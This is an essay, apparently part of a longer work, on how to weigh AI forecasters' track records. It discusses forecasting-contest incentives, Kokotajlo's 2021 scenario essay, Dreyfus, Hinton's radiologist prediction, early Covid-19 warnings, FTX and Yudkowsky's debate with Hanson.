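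Such tactics can still help a contestant win when a contest has many questions, although forecasters have often assumed otherwise. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, which analyses contests where the highest total score wins and each contestant cares only about winning.

In a contest with a single question, exaggerating helps an uninformed forecaster win. Suppose one contestant knows that an event has a 30% chance, while her rival knows nothing. If the rival honestly says 50%, he wins only when the event happens, which is 30% of the time. If he instead picks 0% or 100% at random, he wins 40% of the time, even if she uses her best strategy against him.

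Over many questions, a contestant who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. Say there are 100 such events, each with a 30% chance, and her rival says 50% every time. If she honestly says 30%, she wins as long as fewer than 40 of the events happen, which has a 98% chance. If she says 40%, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22, but she wins as long as fewer than 45 happen, which has a 99.9% chance. Monroe and colleagues prove that a strong enough favourite has this incentive to give up some accuracy to protect her lead, however many questions there are.

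Monroe and colleagues also found conditions under which two contestants will be roughly honest. Both must think they could win, and each must be unsure enough of what the other will say. They expect this to hold in some geopolitical tournaments, so a winner's forecasts may be close to what the winner believed.

AI forecasters compete for reputation without the fixed questions and final score of a tournament. David Manheim, commenting on the 2020 post, noted that tournaments often give prestige for doing well without a matching penalty for doing badly, which rewards risk-taking. An unknown commentator on AI has the same incentive, while an established one has more reason to stay close to what others say. Readers who take both at their word may therefore rely on forecasts that are too bold from the newcomer and too timid from the established expert.

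Tournament organisers can reduce the problem by giving everyone lottery tickets according to their scores, instead of giving the top scorer the whole prize. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess about an election helps in only one of them. Readers can do the same by waiting for a forecaster's next set of predictions.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

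*What 2026 looks like* is the best-known early success in AI scenario writing. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published it on 6 August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The story, which was not a contest entry, describes how AI would develop from 2022 to 2026. He wrote what seemed to him a plausible 2022, assumed it had happened, and then did the same for each later year. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story.

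| The essay's story | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022–23: companies turn language models into chatbots, and hype becomes intense | Broadly right |
| 2024: no substantially bigger models; hype fades; new factories ease the chip shortage | Companies trained some bigger models, hype did not fade and the shortage got worse |
| 2024: the US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs | Right, but the US restricted exports in late 2022 |
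| 2024–26: AI propaganda becomes powerful, and the internet splits into ideological territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025: AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts, and the same methods lead to agents | An AI played it well in 2022, but agents came from other kinds of training |
| 2025: companies make models run longer before answering instead of making them bigger | Largely right |
| 2026: AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right |

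Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* sums up Kokotajlo's earlier essay with "He got it all right", then qualifies this by listing errors. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, had an interest in the essay's reputation because he helped write its sequel, *AI 2027*, which the post announced. Kokotajlo was more modest in his interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He said the essay had turned out closer to reality than he expected, but that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". He also said he had basically missed on propaganda and had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories.

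The most systematic check is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which covers 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. The grader judged 19 of them right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 in 2022 to 5 of 10 in 2023 and 7 of 16 in 2024. Getting just over half fully right is a good result for a story, particularly since the grader thought all the wrong predictions had been at least somewhat speculative.

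The grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after talking to Eli Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2027*. The grader also rated how hard each prediction had been, but did so in 2025, when hindsight bias could already have made the correct ones look easier than they were. Some predictions, such as "The hype is building", were so vague that they would be hard to get wrong. One that deserves more credit is the estimate that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 computing operations. Commenters pointed to a model trained that year with 3 × 10^25.

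OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022, and he left in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Alexander presents the job as a sign that others had noticed the essay's accuracy. But by the end of 2022, only the first of the essay's five years could be checked. If the essay helped him get the job, it was mainly because someone at OpenAI thought the reasoning was good before they knew whether the rest of its predictions would be accurate, so the hiring would not be an example of outcome bias.

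Outcomes mattered much more for the authority Kokotajlo gained later. Alexander's post described the essay's success before the new scenario, and Collier told Kokotajlo that the essay's accuracy made her take *AI 2027* more seriously, although she found parts of it implausible. When she asked how much it should change her mind, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

### How many others tried

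The essay came out of an online workshop that Kokotajlo organised in June 2021 with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group. According to *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), participants were to write plausible histories of the future, called vignettes, and criticise each other's. The other participants' vignettes are the obvious place to look for forecasters who were forgotten.

Forgotten forecasters are hard to find. *AI Vignettes Project* (AI Impacts, 2021) says that only some of the vignettes from two small workshops are in AI Impacts' public collection. *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (AI Impacts, 2021) introduces that collection, which also includes mainstream entertainment, and calls it incomplete. AI Impacts chose entries that seemed plausible or evocative, and gives no scores for how they turned out.

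One rival vignette can still be read in the comments on the workshop announcement. In it, AI makes it easy to produce convincing ideologies, small civil wars break out, ideologues crowd out researchers, and society struggles to make chips as good as before. It gives no dates, so nobody can say yet that it was wrong, but it looks nothing like 2026. Few people remember it, but it might be famous now if it had come true.

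Two small workshops probably produced dozens of vignettes at most. Suppose a writer with no special insight had a 1% chance of producing a story as accurate as Kokotajlo's. The chance that at least one story would be that accurate is 26% with 30 stories and nearly 100% with 1,000. If the true number is closer to 30, luck is a much weaker explanation, though still a possible one.

Other evidence also suggests that few people tried. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that he knew of no alternative that was both as detailed and clearly more plausible. His essay quotes Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write a specific year-by-year account and said he could not write a plausible one unless it involved a ridiculously fast takeoff. Christiano had written stories about AI going wrong, but without dates.

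Still, vignettes may be too narrow a pool. A reader who was impressed by this essay would probably also have been impressed by an accurate interview, blog post or list of predictions from 2021. The pool should therefore include everyone whose forecast would have become famous if it had come true, which is far more than 30 people. Most of them attempted something much easier to get right by luck, so the larger pool doesn't make the essay a fluke. But it does mean that nobody can say precisely how surprising the essay's success was.

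Kokotajlo anticipated some of this. He challenged anyone who later held the essay's errors against him to show a vignette of their own from 2021, and promised to "bow deeply in respect" if it was as detailed and more accurate. This test is fair to a rival forecaster but less fair to a critic who thinks nobody can predict AI in such detail, since that critic had no reason to write a vignette.

It is better to collect predictions whether or not they came true. *2025 in AI predictions* does this for many forecasters and includes several failures that would otherwise be easy to forget. One person predicted that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, by the end of 2025. The best score the grader cites is 37.2%. Another expected that within six months a small model would learn continuously and perform at GPT-4's level, but this did not happen.

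The same counting problem affects claims about whole groups. Collier repeated a remark she had seen online, that "crazy bullish futurists" have a better record on AI than "sensible moderates". Kokotajlo agreed. He named Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had predicted human-level AI by the late 2020s. He said that those who had been too bullish, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were a clear minority. He may be right, but he was working from memory, and survivorship bias distorts judgments most when people rely on memory.

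### Does a long essay rule out luck?

A defender of Kokotajlo could reply that the 1,000 guessers each made only one prediction, while the essay contains 35, and luck should even out over that many.

This is partly right, but the predictions were not independent. Kokotajlo built each year on the one before, so many of them depended on the same idea, that language models would keep improving and companies would turn them first into chatbots and then into agents. If the correlation between any two predictions is 0.5, the 35 predictions carry as much information as about two independent ones, or between four and five if the correlation is 0.2.

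The errors cluster in the same way. Kokotajlo's predictions about propaganda, censorship and a divided internet all failed because they assumed that AI would transform political persuasion. It may be fair to say that he was right in one large bet on language models, wrong in another on politics, and had mixed results on several smaller predictions. He deserves considerable credit for the bet on language models, but less than he would for 19 separate successes.

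Length also gives readers more to choose from, and a long text full of loose predictions will usually contain some that look prophetic. An admirer of the essay can quote the passage about running models for longer, and a critic can quote the one in which Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and payment systems. The 2025 evaluation is better evidence than any quotation because the grader tried to include every meaningful prediction for the years it covered.

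How much credit the large bet deserves depends on who else would have made it. Thane (2025), a commenter on the forum where the essay appeared, asked Kokotajlo whether he had been unusually good at predicting or had simply paid attention to the right things before others did. Kokotajlo, writing about four years after the essay, recalled that it had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him it seemed about right. If his recollection is accurate, the outcome gives him a large likelihood ratio over the general public but only a small one over those insiders, who also deserve some of the credit.

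Kokotajlo answered that paying attention early and then making simple extrapolations is the best way to make unusually good predictions. He has a point, since noticing what matters is a skill, but it gives less of an advantage once everyone is looking at the same thing. Thane, who was following AI closely by 2025, found much of *AI 2027* unsurprising that year and thought many other well-informed people would too.

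The essay also stopped just before its boldest prediction. Kokotajlo said in a later comment that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over that year. He wanted this on the record because he thought many readers with much longer timelines had found the published part reasonable without seeing where it led. The accurate part of the story was what he later called "pretty business-as-usual" growth in AI's abilities. That accuracy supports trusting him about how companies will develop and sell AI systems over the next few years, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI takeover, which depends on steps the essay didn't cover.

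Readers picked him out because his 2021 essay had come true, but many of them already knew his name when *AI 2027* was published in April 2025. This gives his later forecasts an advantage as evidence, because those readers can score them without asking how many other people made forecasts.

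## Earlier swings in reputation: Dreyfus, Hinton, Covid-19 and FTX

Kokotajlo's authority rose after one essay largely came true, and people have been gaining and losing credibility on AI in this way since the 1960s. Hubert Dreyfus and Geoffrey Hinton both lost credibility over what they had said about AI itself. More recently, people have used the Covid-19 pandemic and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to argue about how much a whole community should be trusted on AI.

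### Dreyfus, Simon and the chess champion

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. He and Allen Newell published the prediction in 1958, as Simon (1998) explained in an email. They also predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces some of the evidence behind these predictions. Computers could already design small electric motors, play a fair game of checkers and compose music.

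According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the work of its AI programme under Newell and Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that every part of the field had had a dramatic early success and then run into unexpected difficulties. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960 and had not improved since. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, two years before Simon's deadline.

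Dreyfus thought progress had stalled because people rely on abilities that programmers could not reproduce on a digital computer. One was "fringe consciousness", people's vague awareness of things outside their attention. In his view, tasks that needed such abilities would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", and the only existing prototype was the human brain.

One of his examples shows researchers giving too much weight to a success. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, recalled that three years earlier most people had doubted such a program would exist by 1960. He added that hardly any expert would now deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within another three years. Machines were not doing so by 1963. The doubters' mistake about geometry was some evidence that they underrated the field,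 but it was weak evidence about how hard number theory would be.

In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus's remarks about amateurs and a ten-year-old described how existing chess programs played, and set no limit on later ones. In 1967 he visited the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), played Richard Greenblatt's new chess program, Mac Hack, and lost. Popular accounts make the defeat sound like a refutation. *MacHack Attack* says Dreyfus had asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old, and the anthropology blog CASTAC attributes a similar belief to him.

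AI researchers treated Dreyfus harshly. Newell and Simon criticised his report vigorously, and in a draft MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert accused him of a "budget of fallacies" and titled one chapter "Liars?". Yet beating Dreyfus at chess was no great feat. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a rank amateur, and Greenblatt later remarked that he wasn't a particularly good player.

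The game did deserve some weight, because Dreyfus had described nine years of stagnation in computer chess and two years later a program could beat an amateur. But Simon's deadline passed in the same year with no computer anywhere near the championship, and a fair reader should score both results together. Neither man gave probabilities, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose Simon gave 80% to a computer champion by 1967 and 95% to a program that could at least beat an amateur, while Dreyfus gave 2% and 50%. The probability of the actual result, a program that could beat an amateur but was not champion, is then 95% − 80%, or 15%, for Simon and 50% − 2%, or 48%, for Dreyfus. The year's results therefore favour Dreyfus by about 3 to 1. If Dreyfus would have given only 20% to a program that could at least beat an amateur, the ratio falls to 1.2. Simon comes out ahead only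 if Dreyfus's figure was below 17%, which would be a very uncharitable reading of Dreyfus.

Computers took much longer to master chess than Simon expected. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1984 a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline.

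Deep Blue, a specialised machine, won by searching enormous numbers of positions. Its win counts against Dreyfus's theory as well as Simon's date, because it showed that a computer does not need fringe consciousness to play championship chess. More recent systems give Dreyfus more support. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, noted that neural networks outperformed people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation. The exception was problem solving, though language models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad a year later. These networks learn from examples instead of following the kind of rules that Newell and Simon wrote, and their design is loosely based on the brain, which is roughly where Dreyfus had told people to look. But they run on digital computers, which he had thought would not be enough. He deserves a good deal of credit for seeing that the methods of 1965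 were in trouble and much less for his account of what digital computers could do, but a lost game of chess was weak evidence about either.

### Hinton on radiologists

Dreyfus lost credibility for doubting AI, but Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, lost some for expecting too much of it. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, whom he compared to a cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

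The ten years ended in 2026, with radiologists in short supply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% over the decade. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had increased its radiology staff in Rochester, Minnesota, by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

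Radiologists do use AI. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a tool that one Mayo radiologist helped develop, which saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. Another company's software drafts the conclusions of reports and is meant to save nearly an hour per shift.

Press coverage was harsh, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* is typical. By then Hinton was also well known for warning that AI could threaten humanity, and a young doctor writing in The New Republic discussed the failed prediction alongside those warnings. The doctor knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will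 replace radiologists*, he said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the 2016 conference, distinguishes between Hinton's forecast that AI would take over diagnosis from images and his advice to stop training radiologists. The forecast was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals, insurers and patients would respond, which was outside it.

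Most of the figures that people cite against Hinton concern jobs, which makes them a poor test of his forecast. The number of radiologists could have risen even if AI had read every image better than they did. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the US, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Radiologists also consult with other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Demand for scans has risen too, partly because AI has made them cheaper and faster to produce, and caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Hinton's claim that he meant only image analysis is therefore a reasonable defence of his forecast, but not of his advice, which was about jobs.

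The forecast still missed its main date, as Hinton accepts, and his certainty makes that a serious miss. Suppose "completely obvious" meant a 95% chance within five years. If Hinton is well calibrated, he had a 5% chance of being wrong. If the things he calls obvious come true only half the time, he had a 50% chance. The miss was therefore 10 times as likely if he is overconfident in this way, which justifies a large update and is good reason not to take his certainty about dates at face value.

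Hinton's radiology forecast should count much less against his warnings of catastrophe than against his predictions of how fast AI will advance. He overestimated how fast AI would master one medical task and, if his advice to stop training radiologists counts as a forecast, how fast a profession would change. That is a reason to expect powerful AI later than he predicts and to discount any forecast he makes of sudden mass unemployment. It has little bearing on whether people could control machines much more capable than themselves. A warning that AI *might* escape human control also claims far less certainty than his radiology forecast, which he called "completely obvious".

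Critics who bring up Hinton's radiology forecast seldom mention that he also worked on neural networks for decades while most AI researchers thought them a dead end. His record should include that success too. It was one bold bet, so the earlier cautions about bold predictions that come true also apply to it, but it is much more relevant to what AI will be able to do than hospital staffing is.

### Early warnings about Covid-19

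The rationalists are a loose community, centred on the forum LessWrong, who try to reason better using ideas such as probability theory. They overlap with the effective altruists, who look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many people in both groups worried about AI long before it was a common concern, and many of them also worried about the new coronavirus in February 2020.

The best-known of their warnings is Putanumonit's *Seeing the Smoke*, published on 27 February 2020. Its title refers to an experiment in which people stayed in a room filling with smoke because the others seemed unconcerned. The writer urged readers to stock up on food and medicine, and said he had sold 10% of his shares earlier that month. He called Covid-19 the best "exam" in years for testing whether rationalists do better than common sense, and said he was submitting his answer before anyone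 knew the result.

Two weeks later the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and rationalists soon began to get credit. In April the journalist Tom Chivers wrote in UnHerd that the "nerdy Bay Area tech-rationalist people" he followed had been right weeks before everyone else. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *On "armchair epidemiology"* that his faith in his own ability to recognise people with good judgement, including rationalists, had "only gone up". The 2026 post *Effective altruism has very good epistemics* lists both the pandemic and AI as dangers that effective altruists were right about when most people were sceptical.

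*Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, a post by a forum user called Yarrow, compares the dates of LessWrong posts with what officials, newspapers and the public were doing, and calls the community's claim to have been early "a complete myth".

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–26 January | 37% of Americans tell a pollster they are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US |
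| 2 February | *The New York Times* reports that many leading experts think a pandemic is likely |
| Mid to late February | Posts on LessWrong begin to sound seriously worried |
| 25 February | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warns of severe disruption; San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medication |
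| 28 February | *Seeing the Smoke* appears on LessWrong, a day after its first publication |

This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody else saw the pandemic coming, but weaker evidence that rationalists had no lead at all, because Yarrow mostly counted posts on one forum. Some warnings were on Twitter, and some people in Silicon Valley were already preparing in early February. *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January, before the *Times* article. The comparison also uses one of the most alarming articles from a newspaper that printed reassuring ones too, including one headlined "The pandemic panic".

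People's memories of who first warned about Covid-19 were unreliable within weeks. In comments on Windows on Theory's *Experts shmexperts* (2020), one reader credited the writer Nassim Taleb with tweeting a warning around 5 January. Another searched Taleb's tweets up to 24 January and found nothing about the virus.

The forecasts that people wrote down were less impressive than the reputation. The January post put the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year at over 2%. That was reasonable but hardly a success, since Covid-19 killed far fewer people than that in its first year. In February Kelsey Piper, a journalist with ties to both communities, wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" but might be, and urged people to prepare. Scott Alexander quotes her approvingly in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), but accepts that her sentence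 was wrong as a prediction.

Alexander argues that the people who did well on Covid-19 did so because they thought a 10% chance of disaster was a reason to act. They were no better at predicting epidemics, in his view, and may have given a pandemic the same probability as the experts did. His clearest example is the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people to prepare for Covid-19 in February 2020. In 2014 she had quoted a CDC projection of a million Ebola cases by the end of the year, but there were about 30,000. He doesn't count this as a failure, because she had meant only that the outbreak might be very bad.

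That defence is sound for someone giving advice, but it limits what the Covid-19 record can prove. If, as Alexander says, Tufekci is no better than other people at telling which outbreaks will be disastrous, her success is no reason to trust her probabilities. Likewise, the rationalists' warnings are a reason to take their advice about small risks seriously, but they lend little support to anyone's estimate that the risk from AI is 5% or 50%.

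Forecasting the epidemic's course was hard for everyone. Alexander notes that on 20 February superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of 200,000 cases a month later, which then happened. Chivers reports that in mid-March 18 infectious-disease experts predicted an average of 20,000 confirmed US cases by 29 March. The true figure was 122,653. Superforecasters did better on the next few questions, but one told Chivers that there was "very little signal in three questions". Chivers raised the possibility of survivorship bias, since he was picking out people who had turned out right, but he did not think it was the whole explanation because he had watched the arguments as they happened.

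Gregory Lewis, an effective altruist who researches biological risks and has a background in public health, said in April 2020 that many people in the movement had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" in seeing the danger of Covid-19. But he was scathing about what they said next. He thought the UK government's scientific advisers were weeks ahead of them in weighing policies, and that some amateurs were right only in the way a stopped clock is. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, has credited rationalist writers with changing his mind about policy, though someone replying to Yarrow points out that this partly reflects whose blogs he was reading.

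Even a clear success on Covid-19 would support anyone's views on AI only through two uncertain inferences, from the success to good general judgement and from that judgement to being right about AI. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that rationalists have unusually good general judgement about unfamiliar dangers. People who worry a lot about catastrophes might well have warned about this one anyway, so suppose the chance of an early warning was 60% if their judgement is good and 40% if it is ordinary. After the warning, the reader should be 60% confident that their judgement is good. If people with good judgement have a 50% chance of being right about AI risk and others have a 40% chance, the warning raises the chance that the rationalists are right from 45% to 46%, and even proof of their good judgement would raise it only to 50%.

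A reader who believes that general judgement matters more for AI will get a larger increase, but there are reasons to doubt that belief. In February 2020 anyone could look up case counts, and cases outside China were doubling about every five days, so the main skill was taking exponential growth seriously. That skill may well help with forecasting trends in AI capabilities, but it helps less with judging whether an advanced AI would try to take over, because there is no comparable data and there are no precedents.

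Being right about AI is a better credential for an AI forecaster than being right about Covid-19. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls his first conference of effective altruists in 2015, when he was a journalist and feared that AI was distracting them from global poverty. He now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI back then "much, much more", because several people he met there went on to important careers in the field and some forecasters from that community were very accurate about 2025. Matthews now works for a large funder of AI safety research, and the people he remembers best are bound to include those whose early bets on AI turned out well. His argument also still needs a step from "AI will be a very big deal", which these people were right about, to "AI may be catastrophic", which nobody can score yet.

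### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruists' most famous donor. Its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, gave money to projects meant to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). FTX and the fund collapsed together in November 2022, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had been defrauding customers.

That month, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk* (2022) that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. He was therefore sceptical of their ability to predict existential risks in systems that are "far more complex and also far more distant". He preferred investing in talent and good institutions to fine-tuning predictions about existential risk.

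Nobody at the fund had published a forecast about FTX, so Cowen was judging people on a warning they had failed to give. Several effective altruists replied that he was using "existential risk" in two senses, and that predicting a company's bankruptcy is very different from estimating the chance of an AI takeover this century. They also pointed out that the fund was only months old, and that anyone who had foreseen the collapse could have profited easily by betting against FTX, yet hardly anybody seemed to have done so. *Effective altruism has very good epistemics* similarly argues that market participants had not foreseen the fraud either. Other critics of the movement agreed with Cowen, arguing that the loss of FTX's money reduced the amount of research on existential risk, so the danger to FTX was part of the subject that the people he was judging claimed to understand.

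Failing to warn of a danger is evidence of poor judgement only to the extent that people with good judgement would have warned of it. Suppose good judges of existential risk had a 10% chance of spotting the danger at FTX and poor judges had a 5% chance. Their chances of missing it were then 90% and 95%, so a miss favours poor judgement by only 1.06 to 1. If closeness to Bankman-Fried should have raised the chances of spotting it to 50% for a good judge and 10% for a poor one, the chances of missing it become 50% and 90%, and the ratio rises to 1.8 to 1. Professional investors also missed the fraud, which is a good reason to prefer a ratio near the low end. Anyone who ignored specific warnings about Bankman-Fried deserves a larger penalty, but that penalty should not extend to every researcher the fund paid.

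Cowen's argument is stronger as a complaint about preparation than about prediction. Alexander had said that newspapers in February 2020 could not be excused on the grounds that nobody predicted the Covid-19 pandemic, because a 10% chance of one was reason enough to prepare. FTX was a new company in a volatile industry, so it surely had a substantial chance of failing, even without fraud. The organisations that relied on its money could have planned for that, so they don't have much of an excuse in saying that nobody predicted its collapse.

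Anyone judging effective altruists' views on AI also has to apply the same standard to Covid-19 and FTX. If predicting bankruptcies is too different from predicting AI for FTX to count against them, then predicting epidemics is probably too different for Covid-19 to count much in their favour. The 2026 post adds credit for the pandemic to the movement's credit for AI, but excuses FTX as something nobody could have known. Someone who held the fraud against the movement's views on AI while dismissing its record on the pandemic as luck would make the same mistake in reverse.

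FTX is most relevant to opinions about AI that depend on opinions about people. Cowen wrote that many real sources of existential risk come down to "hubris and human frailty". A forecaster who expects AI to go well because a particular company's leaders are careful and honest is making the kind of judgement that failed with Bankman-Fried, so a reader has reason to ask how the forecaster judged him.

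## The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's track record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about AI since the 1990s, so his record is a more direct test of judgement about AI than the Covid-19 pandemic or the collapse of FTX. His essays did much to create the rationalist community, and he helped found the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. By 2022 he was saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Few readers can check his reasons themselves, so many ask how his earlier predictions turned out. They get very different answers because he has made many claims but put a probability and a date on hardly any of them.

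### The debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog they then shared. MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden growth from modest abilities to overwhelming ones. Yudkowsky pictured a small team, much like the AI teams of the time, finding deep new insights and writing a program in a basement that could improve its own code. Each improvement would make the program better at finding the next, and the project would soon overtake the rest of the world.

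Hanson doubted that any project could pull so far ahead. He expected AI to come from many companies that would sell one another specialised parts, and he thought accumulated knowledge would matter more than clever design, which the two men called "architecture". He also expected human-level AI to take centuries. Christiano, who has defended parts of both positions, later said that neither man was at all concrete about how fast the change would be. Without stated probabilities, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio between their views.

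People have tried to score the debate, starting with Yudkowsky. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played a match against a Go champion. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, which drew lessons from the way AlphaGo seemed to play even games and then win them. AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and he added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated what he had written.

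In 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side of the debate with Robin Hanson, because centuries of human Go knowledge, the kind of thing Hanson thought would slow AI down, had turned out to be unnecessary. But he also wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

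Yudkowsky could be right on both counts. If he had given such fast progress a 10% chance, Hanson 2% and the person who took his bet 40%, the result would favour Yudkowsky over Hanson by 5 to 1 and the other bettor over Yudkowsky by 4 to 1. But neither debater had written down a number, so each was in effect choosing his own probability after the event. Hanson replied that he had never claimed all the simple, general tools had already been found, and that one more was little evidence either way. If his view also gave AlphaGo Zero a 10% chance, the result favours neither him nor Yudkowsky.

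### Jotto999 and the Metaculus forecasts

In the exchanges with Christiano that led to the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky wrote that "I came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate". He added that his early judgement of AI's importance had held up better than that of the early effective altruists.

That claim was one target of Jotto999's May 2022 LessWrong post, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, says nobody can predict recessions, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Yudkowsky had not met the requirements Jotto999 set for forecasters who want prestige: to register their predictions in advance, word them so clearly that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

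Yudkowsky's remarks about Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had provoked the post. In April 2022 the site's predicted date for a weak form of general AI moved about five years closer, and he wrote of watching others update "in excruciatingly predictable directions". In May DeepMind published Gato, a single system that could handle language and play games, and the date jumped closer again. Yudkowsky said he had not updated at all.

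David Johnston, who had forecast on that question, gave a good reason for the jump. He had doubted that anyone would bother to combine those abilities in one system. Gato removed that doubt, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Someone could make that change without having underestimated what AI could do. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky on this point because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published, but he also said that Yudkowsky barely had a track record. After his objection, Jotto999 changed the charge from Yudkowsky having "claimed" a great record to his having "implied" one.

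Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his April remark had implicitly predicted another shift within three years, and that one had come within a month. A commenter called artifex answered that the median fluctuates enough that it was likely to move five years earlier at some point in three years, whatever one believed. The median on Metaculus's question about general AI went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September and was later back at 2038, which was hardly "excruciatingly predictable". Another commenter, Eli Tyre, pointed out that if Metaculus had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten it.

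The commenters also looked for forecasts that did count towards Yudkowsky's track record. One found a public registry in which he had lost two bets and won none. One bet was at even odds, and in the other he staked 1 to win 20. A bet at 20 to 1 is worth taking at any probability above about 5%, so losing it is very weak evidence of bad judgement. Another commenter remembered that he had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the stock market reached its low for the year. The timing was striking, but nobody in the thread knew how many similar attempts he had made.

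Yudkowsky had said he avoided numbers because he feared his "verbalized probabilities" would be "stupider than" his intuitions, although he conceded that his behaviour implied a median date for advanced AI well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that an uncertain forecaster can state a wide range, and that practice improves the numbers. This seems right, because a forecaster whose intuition really is vague loses little by stating a wide range, and other people can then check whether the intuition is any good. A later reviewer on LessWrong agreed with the post's main point but thought it had singled out Yudkowsky unfairly, since few people in the community have a substantial forecasting record.

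### Scoring the same debate both ways

The comments under the post also contain the most careful attempt to decide who won the 2008 debate. Zack Davis, another commenter, pointed out that Hanson was clearly wrong to expect AI to use CYC, a huge hand-built collection of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing, and CYC now looks like a dead end.

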